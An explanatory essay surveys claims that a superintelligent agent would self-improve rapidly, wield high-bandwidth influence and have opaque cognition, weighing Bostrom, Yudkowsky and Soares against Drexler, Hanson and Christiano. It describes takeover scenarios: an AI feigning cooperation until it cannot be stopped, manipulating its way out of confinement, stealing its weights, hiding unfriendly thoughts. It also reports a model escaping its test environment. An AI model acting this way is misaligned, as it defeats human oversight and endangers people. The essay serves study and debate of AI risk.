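# Three characteristics attributed to a superintelligent agent: rapid self-improvement, high-bandwidth influence and opaque cognition

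## What a superintelligent agent is said to be like

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system whose cognitive abilities far exceed those of humans in almost every field. The term now nearly always refers to artificial intelligence (AI), though some earlier writers also included enhanced humans or networks of people and computers. Writers who fear a catastrophe from AI often attribute three further characteristics to such a system. It could redesign itself quickly, it could act on the world through many channels at once, and people could not understand its thinking well enough to supervise it.

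Superintelligence is defined by a standard of performance, and none of these three characteristics is part of that definition. They raise separate, mostly factual questions about how fast a system that met the standard would change, how much power it would have and how well people could understand it.

### Two standards, and what "agent" adds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word to mean any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AlphaGo, a program that beats the best human players at the board game Go, falls far short of this because it is superhuman in only one domain. Bostrom's definition leaves unclear which humans the system has to beat, and how many of them at once.

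Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher and more specific bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large organisations. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group is limited to 2010 technology because people without that limit could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then using it to solve the problem.

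The strength of a claim about superintelligence depends on which standard is used. For example, the claim that a superintelligence could out-plan a government ministry is nearly true by definition under the DeepMind standard, but it is an open question under Bostrom's, since a system might beat every individual specialist and still lose to a few thousand of them working together. The DeepMind standard also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies of one model running in parallel, which makes it harder to distinguish one system from many.

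An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, which can affect what it observes next. In the theory behind the DeepMind report, the environment also gives the agent a numerical reward. The agent's intelligence is the average reward it earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate that average, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to support the idea that intelligence runs along a continuum. In everyday AI engineering, an AI agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses software tools and sees the results. A system that only answered questions might be extremely intelligent but barely an agent, and the three claims are mainly about systems that act.

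### How current models are made and run

Developers build today's leading AI systems around large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the numbers inside this function, called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

Training starts with weights that are close to random. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the prediction more accurate. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. In later rounds of training, people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The developers know the program completely, but it mostly specifies how to multiply and add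 the numbers and doesn't describe what they stand for.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, and every user of that model gets the same ones. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input, differ from one input to the next. If the model has detected that a question is about tax law, or that somebody is testing it, the activations contain a trace of this.

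Because a model's weights are a computer file, an operator can copy them exactly and run thousands of instances at once. Genewein and colleagues list several such advantages of digital systems over brains. An operator can pause an instance, back it up, move it to faster hardware or restore it with its memory intact. Identical instances can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments to their weights, which human colleagues cannot do. All of these advantages grow with computing power.

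Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This takes more computation but improves answers to hard questions. The chain of thought affects the result because the model takes its own earlier text as input when producing the next part. But it is still an output, not a transcript of the model's activations.

To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that watches its output for requests to run code, search for a page or send a message. The software carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next one. The agent's abilities therefore depend on its permissions as well as on the model, so the same model may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous if it has an administrator's password.

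### The three claims, weak and strong

Each of the three claims has a modest version that is fairly easy to accept and a much stronger one. Arguments about superintelligence often go wrong when they use evidence for the modest version to support the stronger one.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. In the weak form, AI does part of the work. Genewein and colleagues think such loops are arguably already running, citing automated searches for better network designs, AI help with chip design and the everyday use of AI to write research code. People still choose the goals and judge the results. In the strong form, AI does all of the research and development, and progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of human labour and computing power stays fixed.

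That strong form makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. Progress at a laboratory with no human researchers left might still slow down, because each improvement was harder to find than the last or because experiments took as long as before. Genewein and colleagues accept that self-improvement may fizzle out fairly quickly, partly because there may not be good enough ways to check whether a new system is really better. The phrase "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, is also used in different ways. Some writers mean only that growth would be very fast, while others mean a curve that, taken literally, would reach infinity at a finite date.

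The weak form of high-bandwidth influence is about how many channels a system has and how fast they are. Current language models can read several books in seconds, and copies of one model can hold a very large number of conversations at once. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, more or less literally, talk to every employee, and so do without many of the management layers that human organisations need.

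The strong form concerns power and is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry notes that this threshold changes over time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from present and future attacks.

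The two forms differ greatly. Bandwidth measures only how much a system can send and receive, while its power depends on whether those messages have effects such as opening a lock, moving money or changing somebody's mind. An agent could send a million emails in an hour without persuading anyone.

Opacity covers three claims. The most modest is that a model's internals are hard to read. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation and still not know what the model represents or computes. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and better tools might solve the problem.

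A second claim is that the chain of thought may leave out or misstate what produced the answer, so that even a supervisor who reads it carefully could be misled. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training rewarded answers that scored well and did little to make the reasoning text an accurate account of how they were produced.

The strongest claim is that people could not follow a superintelligence's plans even if it explained them honestly. A mundane version of this claim concerns volume. Genewein and colleagues list as an open problem how people could steer very large groups of agents whose output is too big for anyone to read in full. A deeper version concerns the quality of the thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong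 superhumanity", a mind of a different order, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. Given enough time, people could in principle follow the reasoning of a superintelligence that was only fast, but more time would not help if the gap between it and people were like the gap between people and dogs.

Progress on one of these three problems does not necessarily carry over to the others. Even if researchers could read a network's activations perfectly, they might find a plan that nobody can evaluate. A network they cannot read might still propose a bridge design that any competent engineer can check.

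### Where the claims come from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described early versions of all three characteristics. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected such machines to link up so closely that they would act as one, whereas human committees rely on "the slow medium of speech". In a note to the essay, he suggested saying that a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He guessed that these developments would come in 1978.

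In a passage that later writers quote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a sound guess, but declined to predict what principles machine-designed machines would use.

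Vinge took up the argument in 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He described progress that creates still more intelligent entities on ever shorter timescales, called the result "the Singularity", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought it impractical to keep such a system locked up, because a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with helpful advice that would also free it.

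The three claims appear almost side by side in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early attempt to work out how to build an AI that stays benevolent. Its default scenario was a "seed AI", designed to improve itself, that becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky listed several assumptions that a designer should make, including rapid and self-directed changes to the AI's own architecture, a drastic imbalance of power in its favour, and "opaque cognition", meaning that the AI would probably succeed if it tried to hide unfriendly thoughts. Yudkowsky called these assumptions conservative in the engineer's sense, meaning that they were safety margins rather than forecasts, just as the builder of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic. Yudkowsky did, however, also judge an extremely rapid takeoff to be the most likely outcome. Later discussion has not always kept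 the safety margins separate from the predictions. By 2014 Bostrom had dropped the word "singularity", which had acquired too many meanings and religious overtones, and returned to Good's term "intelligence explosion" in a book on the subject.

### Why each claim needs its own evidence

Good's argument establishes that a system better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing AI systems, because that is intellectual work. It does not establish how much better the next system would be or how long it would take to build, so it is consistent with a small gain every five years or a large one every week. The definition of superintelligence likewise leaves the degree of influence and opacity open. It more or less implies superhuman skill at planning or persuasion, but not how much a system could achieve with that skill against locked doors, slow factories and suspicious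 people.

These characteristics occur separately in existing technology. A strong chess program makes moves that grandmasters struggle to explain, but it influences nothing beyond the chessboard. The software that ranks posts on a large social network affects what a billion people read, but it does not redesign itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway, and that each step needs its own argument.

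The claims bear on each other, even though the evidence for each is separate. Rapid redesign would make opacity worse, since researchers might still be studying one system when its successor was already at work. The strong claim about influence also seems to depend heavily on the strong claim about self-improvement. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, agreed that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they took the rest of the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such rapid changes.

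## The view that one system would have all three characteristics

The best-known case for expecting all three characteristics in one system comes from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They start from Good's intelligence explosion, argue that intelligence on that scale would bring power, and give two reasons why people could not follow what the system was doing. Bostrom's 2014 book treats a resulting catastrophe as a serious danger. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

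### Good's argument in steps

Good needed only a few sentences. With its unstated steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The successor is also a better designer, so it can design a better successor in turn, and so on.
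5. The improvements do not shrink so fast, or take so long, that the process stalls near the human level.
6. So machine intelligence soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps if people had not already built the best possible machine, which is easy to accept. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good left step 4 implicit.

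The argument depends on step 5, because steps 1 to 4 are true in all of the following cases. If each round of redesign brings half the gain of the round before, the gains never add up to more than twice the first one, however many rounds there are. If each round brings nine tenths of the previous gain, the total is at most ten times the first gain, which could be a little or a lot. If each round brings more than the one before, the gains keep growing until something outside the process stops them.

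In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky accepts that the argument depends on this point. He calls it the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one further neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. The only change is a little extra uranium, and the individual collisions are the same in both cases. They suspect that human evolution crossed a similar threshold, because only humans have gone to the moon, although a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times as large.

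This is a reasonable argument that thresholds exist, but it doesn't show where one is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows which change in human brains made the difference, or how far AI systems are from an equivalent point. Size alone is a poor candidate for such a change, because they estimate in their notes, based partly on an unofficial figure, that OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years, and they acknowledge that progress still looks incremental from some points of view.

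### Bostrom's account of takeoff

Bostrom described the same process as a rate of change:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI surprisingly quickly.

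His main reason was that a project would reach a point he called the crossover. At first people do most of the work, so O depends on how many researchers a project has and how much money it spends. After the crossover, the system itself does most of the work, so O rises with I.

The crossover doesn't by itself guarantee an explosion, because growth after it depends on R, the difficulty of the next improvement. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential for as long as the fall continues. If R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out and intelligence increases by the same amount every year. If R rises faster than that, progress slows down even though the system is doing all the work of improving itself.

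One of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that R might be low around the human level was that a new system might have unused resources within easy reach. It could move to much more hardware, or read the whole internet at machine speed. In *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of this chapter in Grace's reading group, one participant asked why those resources would still be unused. A project that could improve its system with more text or more computers would presumably have done so long before the system reached human level. Another participant replied that a system below some level might be unable to read at all, so the gain would come all at once, but conceded that the sudden jump would then need its own explanation. For text, the history of language models supports the first participant's objection, because developers trained them on enormous quantities of it while the models were still fairly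 weak.

Another complaint in the same discussion was that Bostrom never said roughly where the crossover lies or how much O would grow. Many technologies attract more effort when they become exciting, and they don't take over the world. The equation is also hard to put numbers into because intelligence has no agreed unit. A quantity that doubles every year on a linear scale rises by a constant amount each year on a logarithmic one, so the shape of the curve for I depends partly on the choice of scale. Claims about how long a system takes to do a particular piece of research are easier to test, and evaluators now try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

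### From intelligence to power

Bostrom broke the route from intelligence to power into six tasks, and said that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them. The tasks are:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategising, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for recruiting people and talking its way out of confinement
- hacking, for taking over computers, money and infrastructure
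- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, for earning money to buy whatever it lacks

A system need not start with all six. The chapter summary in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, describes an AI that is good at AI research and uses this skill to build social skills. Participants agreed that intelligence amplification looks the most important, but thought that other starting points might also work. An extremely persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and one good at hacking or business could pay them to do so.

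In Bostrom's illustrative scenario, researchers build a system that can improve AI. The system improves itself until it has all six superpowers, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Whether it gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with its project's lead over rivals. A project with a six-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before its rival started, but the rival would go through most of a ten-year takeoff alongside it.

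Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* states the link between skill and power more boldly. (Arbital was an online encyclopaedia, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) A superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving away a two-stone head start. By analogy, a sufficiently capable AI might start with $1,000 and take over the stock market within a month, or defeat the world's armed forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. These are illustrations, and the Go analogy also supports the opposite conclusion, because a human with a large enough head start wins however well the machine plays. The outcome depends on how large humanity's head start is, which can't be inferred from Go.

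The historical argument is that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their mental faculties, so a much larger improvement should bring much more power. *Superintelligence 8* raises a good objection. A specific ability to store and pass on information, rather than general intelligence, may have set humans apart. If so, human power comes mostly from what many people have accumulated over thousands of years, which one very clever newcomer would not automatically have. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI system would start with most of the written record.

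They also think that superintelligence may not be necessary. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that even a system comparable to a moderately gifted human genius would beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without rest. As evidence that software can acquire resources, they cite a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked its followers for money to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Because those followers gave willingly, the case shows that an AI system can obtain a lot of money, but not that it could take power from people who are trying to keep it.

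### Grown rather than designed

One argument for opacity starts from how developers make neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", since training sets the weights instead of a person choosing them. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also from the supplement to their book, contrasts these systems with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted the effect of changing it.

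They describe themselves as fans of interpretability and praise some of its results, but guess that the field is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Part of the difficulty is finding the right level of description. Describing the quantum fields in a car's differential would be accurate but wouldn't help someone understand how the differential works. A network's arithmetic is likewise the wrong level for explaining a particular answer.

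People who are much more optimistic about AI accept this premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that when a generative model summarises a document, nobody knows precisely why it chose those words. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that the makers of the leading models still did not know exactly how those models think.

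Yudkowsky and Soares's next claim is more controversial. They argue that training rewards behaviour, so it shapes a system's motives only indirectly. Evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sucralose, which contains no energy. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it with some odd preference that happened to produce helpful behaviour in training. By a preference they mean only a tendency like that of a chess program, which acts as if it wants to win. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, test the results and change course. That difference is real, but how much it helps depends on whether the engineers can tell what training has produced, which opaque cognition makes difficult.

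### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

The other argument for opacity would apply even to a perfectly legible machine. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played better than they did. As they grew more confident that the program was strong, they became less sure of its next move but more sure that it would win.

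A thought experiment shows that this differs from ordinary ignorance. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think it is to choose each option. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same against either program, but your forecast for the outcome of the game is very different. A move you thought unlikely should worry you if Deep Blue makes it, because it is probably a good move for reasons you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

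The name comes from Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the argument holds only where perfect play is out of reach. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can predict a superhuman player well enough, because the game leaves no room for superhuman play. A reader's comment on that page adds that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right. The limit is time, though a large program would take an absurd amount of it.

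*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) extends the idea from single moves to whole strategies. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its options in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A surprising strategy also doesn't prove that an agent is cleverer than people, since a weaker program that searches in unfamiliar places can surprise them too.

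In the strong form, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wants a cooler house. This person might sensibly suggest running river water through the house. However intelligent they were, they would not know that a gas cools when it expands or that electricity can drive a compressor, so they would have no reason to expect the air conditioner to work until somebody explained the physics or switched it on.

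*Strong uncontainability*, a companion article, lists considerations on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and has many unexplored parts, so a very capable agent might find ways of influencing people that nobody would recognise as influence. Chemistry is much better understood, and it seems safe to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A medieval reader would have been wrong to set similar limits, but modern physics has passed far more tests than medieval physics had. The medieval example therefore supports strong uncontainability more in some fields than in others.

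Deep Blue appears in both arguments for opacity and shows that they are independent. Its engineers could read every number in it but could not predict its moves. They could still predict the result because they knew it was trying to win at chess. If nobody can read the goals of a grown network, it is unclear what result to predict.

Yudkowsky answers that some means are useful for almost any end. Anybody who found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables could tell that it moved energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, a superintelligence with unknown goals would probably want energy, materials and freedom from interference, and people would be in the way. This is plausible for an agent whose goals have no natural limit, but less convincing for one that wants something modest and then stops.

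### How each characteristic is said to strengthen the others

Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the three characteristics as parts of one process. Self-improvement adds to influence most directly, since a system that can redesign itself can give itself whatever skills it lacks. Influence also aids self-improvement, because a system that can break into computers or earn money can get more hardware. *Advanced agent properties* lists this route and notes that skill at programming could also help a system hide information in its own workings.

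Opaque cognition protects the other two characteristics, because people who could see that a system was planning to copy itself would stop it. A system that understood its operators well enough would therefore have a reason to show them what they expected to see. Rapid self-improvement would outpace the people who study each system, and it might also make several safety methods fail at once, before anyone had learned from the first failure.

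Opaque cognition could also slow self-improvement. *Vinge's Principle* notes that an agent building a more intelligent successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. A system that cared about its goals would therefore face its own version of the problem that worries Yudkowsky. If its successor were also a grown network, the system might be unable to read it, and caution could slow the process. The system might also solve this problem or not care about it.

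### Which steps are logic and which are bets

The only deductive parts of this case are step 3 of Good's argument and the point that a weaker player cannot, without help, predict every move of a stronger one in a game too complicated for perfect play. The rest are uncertain empirical claims: that returns on reinvestment stay high, that skill can overcome a large material disadvantage, that interpretability will not catch up, and that training produces goals incompatible with human survival.

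The chess analogy makes one of these bets look more like a deduction than it is. People are confident that a modern chess program will beat them because such programs have beaten people in thousands of games. No comparable record exists for superintelligence against humanity. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information, and much of the world is harder to predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks the ball hits, and no amount of intelligence can predict the ball's path beyond that point. An agent can win without perfect foresight, as good generals do, but it will sometimes fail.

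Yudkowsky and Soares say that slower self-improvement would give humanity more time but would not change their conclusion. They think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Kraus's review suggests that speed matters more than they allow. If capabilities rise without a sharp break, researchers can test safety methods on each generation of systems before they build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect these methods to fail suddenly at some point.

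Kraus also doubts their fictional account of a takeover. At the start of the story, a system called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet the world has no meaningful AI regulation and fails to notice what is happening. Kraus thinks such inattention is unrealistic today and would be even less plausible once AI systems are as capable as Sable. Sable also steals a copy of its own weights and starts a pandemic, and Kraus suggests that tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories could make both difficult.

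They offer a clearer test for opacity, which is whether engineers can understand a network roughly as well as IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue. They would still spend a billion dollars on trying to reach that level of understanding. Success would remove one of their main premises but not their whole case, because they also hold that engineers could see a problem without being able to fix it. *Strong uncontainability* asks whether people could cut off an AI's channels to the world so thoroughly that it had no interesting options left, and whether they could at best be nearer 20 or 80 per cent confident that the containment would hold.

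None of these tests would settle the overall conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise it as unfalsifiable in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The criticism is fair to the extent that Yudkowsky and Soares predict an outcome but decline to predict the path to it, so the failure of any particular path is little evidence against their prediction. The separate claims are much easier to check than the outcome, and somebody who becomes less confident in one of them should become somewhat less confident in the overall conclusion.

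## The view that these powers would be spread over many systems

Other writers accept that machines may become superhuman at almost everything, but expect this capability to be spread across many AI systems, people and institutions, and to build up gradually. The engineer Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano have each defended a version of this view. Either expectation could be right without the other. One company might pull steadily ahead of everyone else over ten years, or a sudden breakthrough might reach the whole industry within a month.

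### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He starts from the observation that developers build systems to perform tasks for somebody. He calls these tasks services, and he calls his model "Comprehensive AI Services" because the services would eventually cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services.

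AI research is also a set of tasks. One system might propose network designs and another might test them, while people decide what to build. Better systems for these tasks speed up the next round of research, which produces even better systems. This is recursive improvement, but no system has rewritten itself, and none needs a goal beyond its own task.

The most important part of the argument is the order of events. In Bostrom's scenario, an agent first improves itself and then uses its new abilities against a world that lacks them. Drexler replies that any technique for self-improvement would speed up ordinary AI development first, so by the time somebody could build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would already have many kinds of superintelligent services and could use some for defence. His conclusion depends on how widely those services are available. A developer that kept its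 best techniques to itself for a year might recreate the situation Bostrom fears.

Drexler also distinguishes the ability to learn from competence at a task. A person has both, but a developer can train a system in one place and release a fixed copy that does a single job. In his example, a translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of physics and politics, because that knowledge improves translations, and still do nothing except translate.

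### Many small improvements or a few big ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same issue in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might leap ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that economies rarely grow this way. Most growth comes from many small improvements, and firms buy most of their tools from other firms instead of inventing them. He imagined a company that plans to secretly develop a set of tools, each of which helps improve the others, until it can outcompete everyone. Few people would believe in such a plan, and Hanson asked what made AI different.

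Yudkowsky answered that an AI could recursively improve its own ability to make improvements, whereas a company with better tools still relies on the same human brains. He also doubted that AI projects with different designs could usefully trade what their systems had learned.

Later evidence supports Hanson on the size of the improvements. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. They attribute this largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hanson's assumption that projects would share their improvements has less support. Developers sell access to their models but keep many of their methods secret. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes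 that when the independent evaluator METR assessed Anthropic's research progress, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies.

Christiano's case, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, is about pace. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades.

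Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. If many companies are competing, they will use the slightly worse one as soon as it is worth the money. The world will therefore already be changing quickly when the better system arrives, so that system will have a smaller advantage over its surroundings. Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should miss fewer large gains.

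The weak point in Christiano's argument is the assumption that a slightly worse system is only slightly less useful. If AI research has a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's nuclear analogy, researchers might see little sign of it in earlier systems. The argument is stronger for tasks where an imperfect system is still useful, which include most of what language models do.

### Superintelligence as a collective

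A collection of systems might itself become superintelligent, which Genewein and colleagues treat as one of four routes from human-level AI to ASI. Agents that are each no cleverer than a person could form something like a fully automated corporation and solve problems that no member could solve alone. The group might consist of copies following a central plan, or different agents that coordinate through prices and auctions. A market in AI services, like the one Drexler describes, could produce such a group without anyone designing it.

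Adding agents to a team is not enough to make this process recursive, because a bigger team also needs more coordination. Specialisation would have to free up resources that the group could use to grow and specialise further. In their example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even if he had every relevant book. Today's AI teams mostly gain from working in parallel. Their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, and it is an open question whether such uniform groups can benefit from a real division of labour.

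Whether such a group counts as one system or many is partly a matter of definition. It matters more whether its members pursue a common goal and whether they would expose one another's mistakes.

Salvaggio asks what "self" means in recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues use the word only in a structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. Salvaggio thinks the boundary of the system matters more. He compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Agents that are instances of one trained model tend to converge, so the loop needs variety and some outside signal of what counts as better. Mathematics and programming offer such signals because a computer can check many answers, but there is no comparable signal for choosing a worthwhile research question.

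If Salvaggio is right, the self-improving system currently includes the people who write the tests and supply new ideas, which fits the distributed view. This might not last, because he also says that automating variety is not impossible, and each signal that developers automate would shift another part of the improvement loop from people to the machine.

### Whether competition favours agents

The main objection to Drexler is that competition would push people towards integrated, autonomous agents even if separate services were safer. An earlier version of this debate contrasted agents with "tools". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It finds the route that scores best and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out the step of acting on the result.

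Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why people won't keep reviewing what AI systems do. The first is economic. By Amdahl's law, if a human reviewer takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, making everything else infinitely fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1/*h*. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can become at most twice as fast. The second reason is that people may stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams of humans and programs, people at first improved the play by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but by about 2007 human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

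Second, agency helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult a database should get better results from the same resources. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool if it has learned when acting doesn't help. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

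The short post *Tools want to become agents* considers a person who asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Drexler's model includes agents as one kind of product among many. He argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI systems. Speed matters much less in choosing a long-term plan than in steering a car, and someone choosing among several excellent plans loses little by picking the second best.

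Amdahl's law supports Drexler's reply when human approval takes up a small share of a project's time. If AI systems take 99 days to carry out a project and a person takes one day to approve it, removing the person saves 1 per cent of the time. But if the systems become fast enough to finish in a day, approval takes half the total time, and removing it doubles the speed. Drexler's reply is therefore strongest for decisions that are rare compared with the work that follows, and it weakens as that work gets faster.

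Branwen was right on the narrower question of which products companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it. An agent that spends a day on one programming assignment may still be closer to a Drexler service than to a system with its own plans for the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this difference to shrink, since training on harder problems tends to make systems more driven. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model was pursuing its assigned goal but went outside the assignment to reach it, so a narrow task does not always keep behaviour narrow.

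### A team of agents proves Fermat's Last Theorem

A project in August 2026 shows what a directed collection of agents can do. Anthropic used dozens of agents running Claude, its language model, to rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents finished in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

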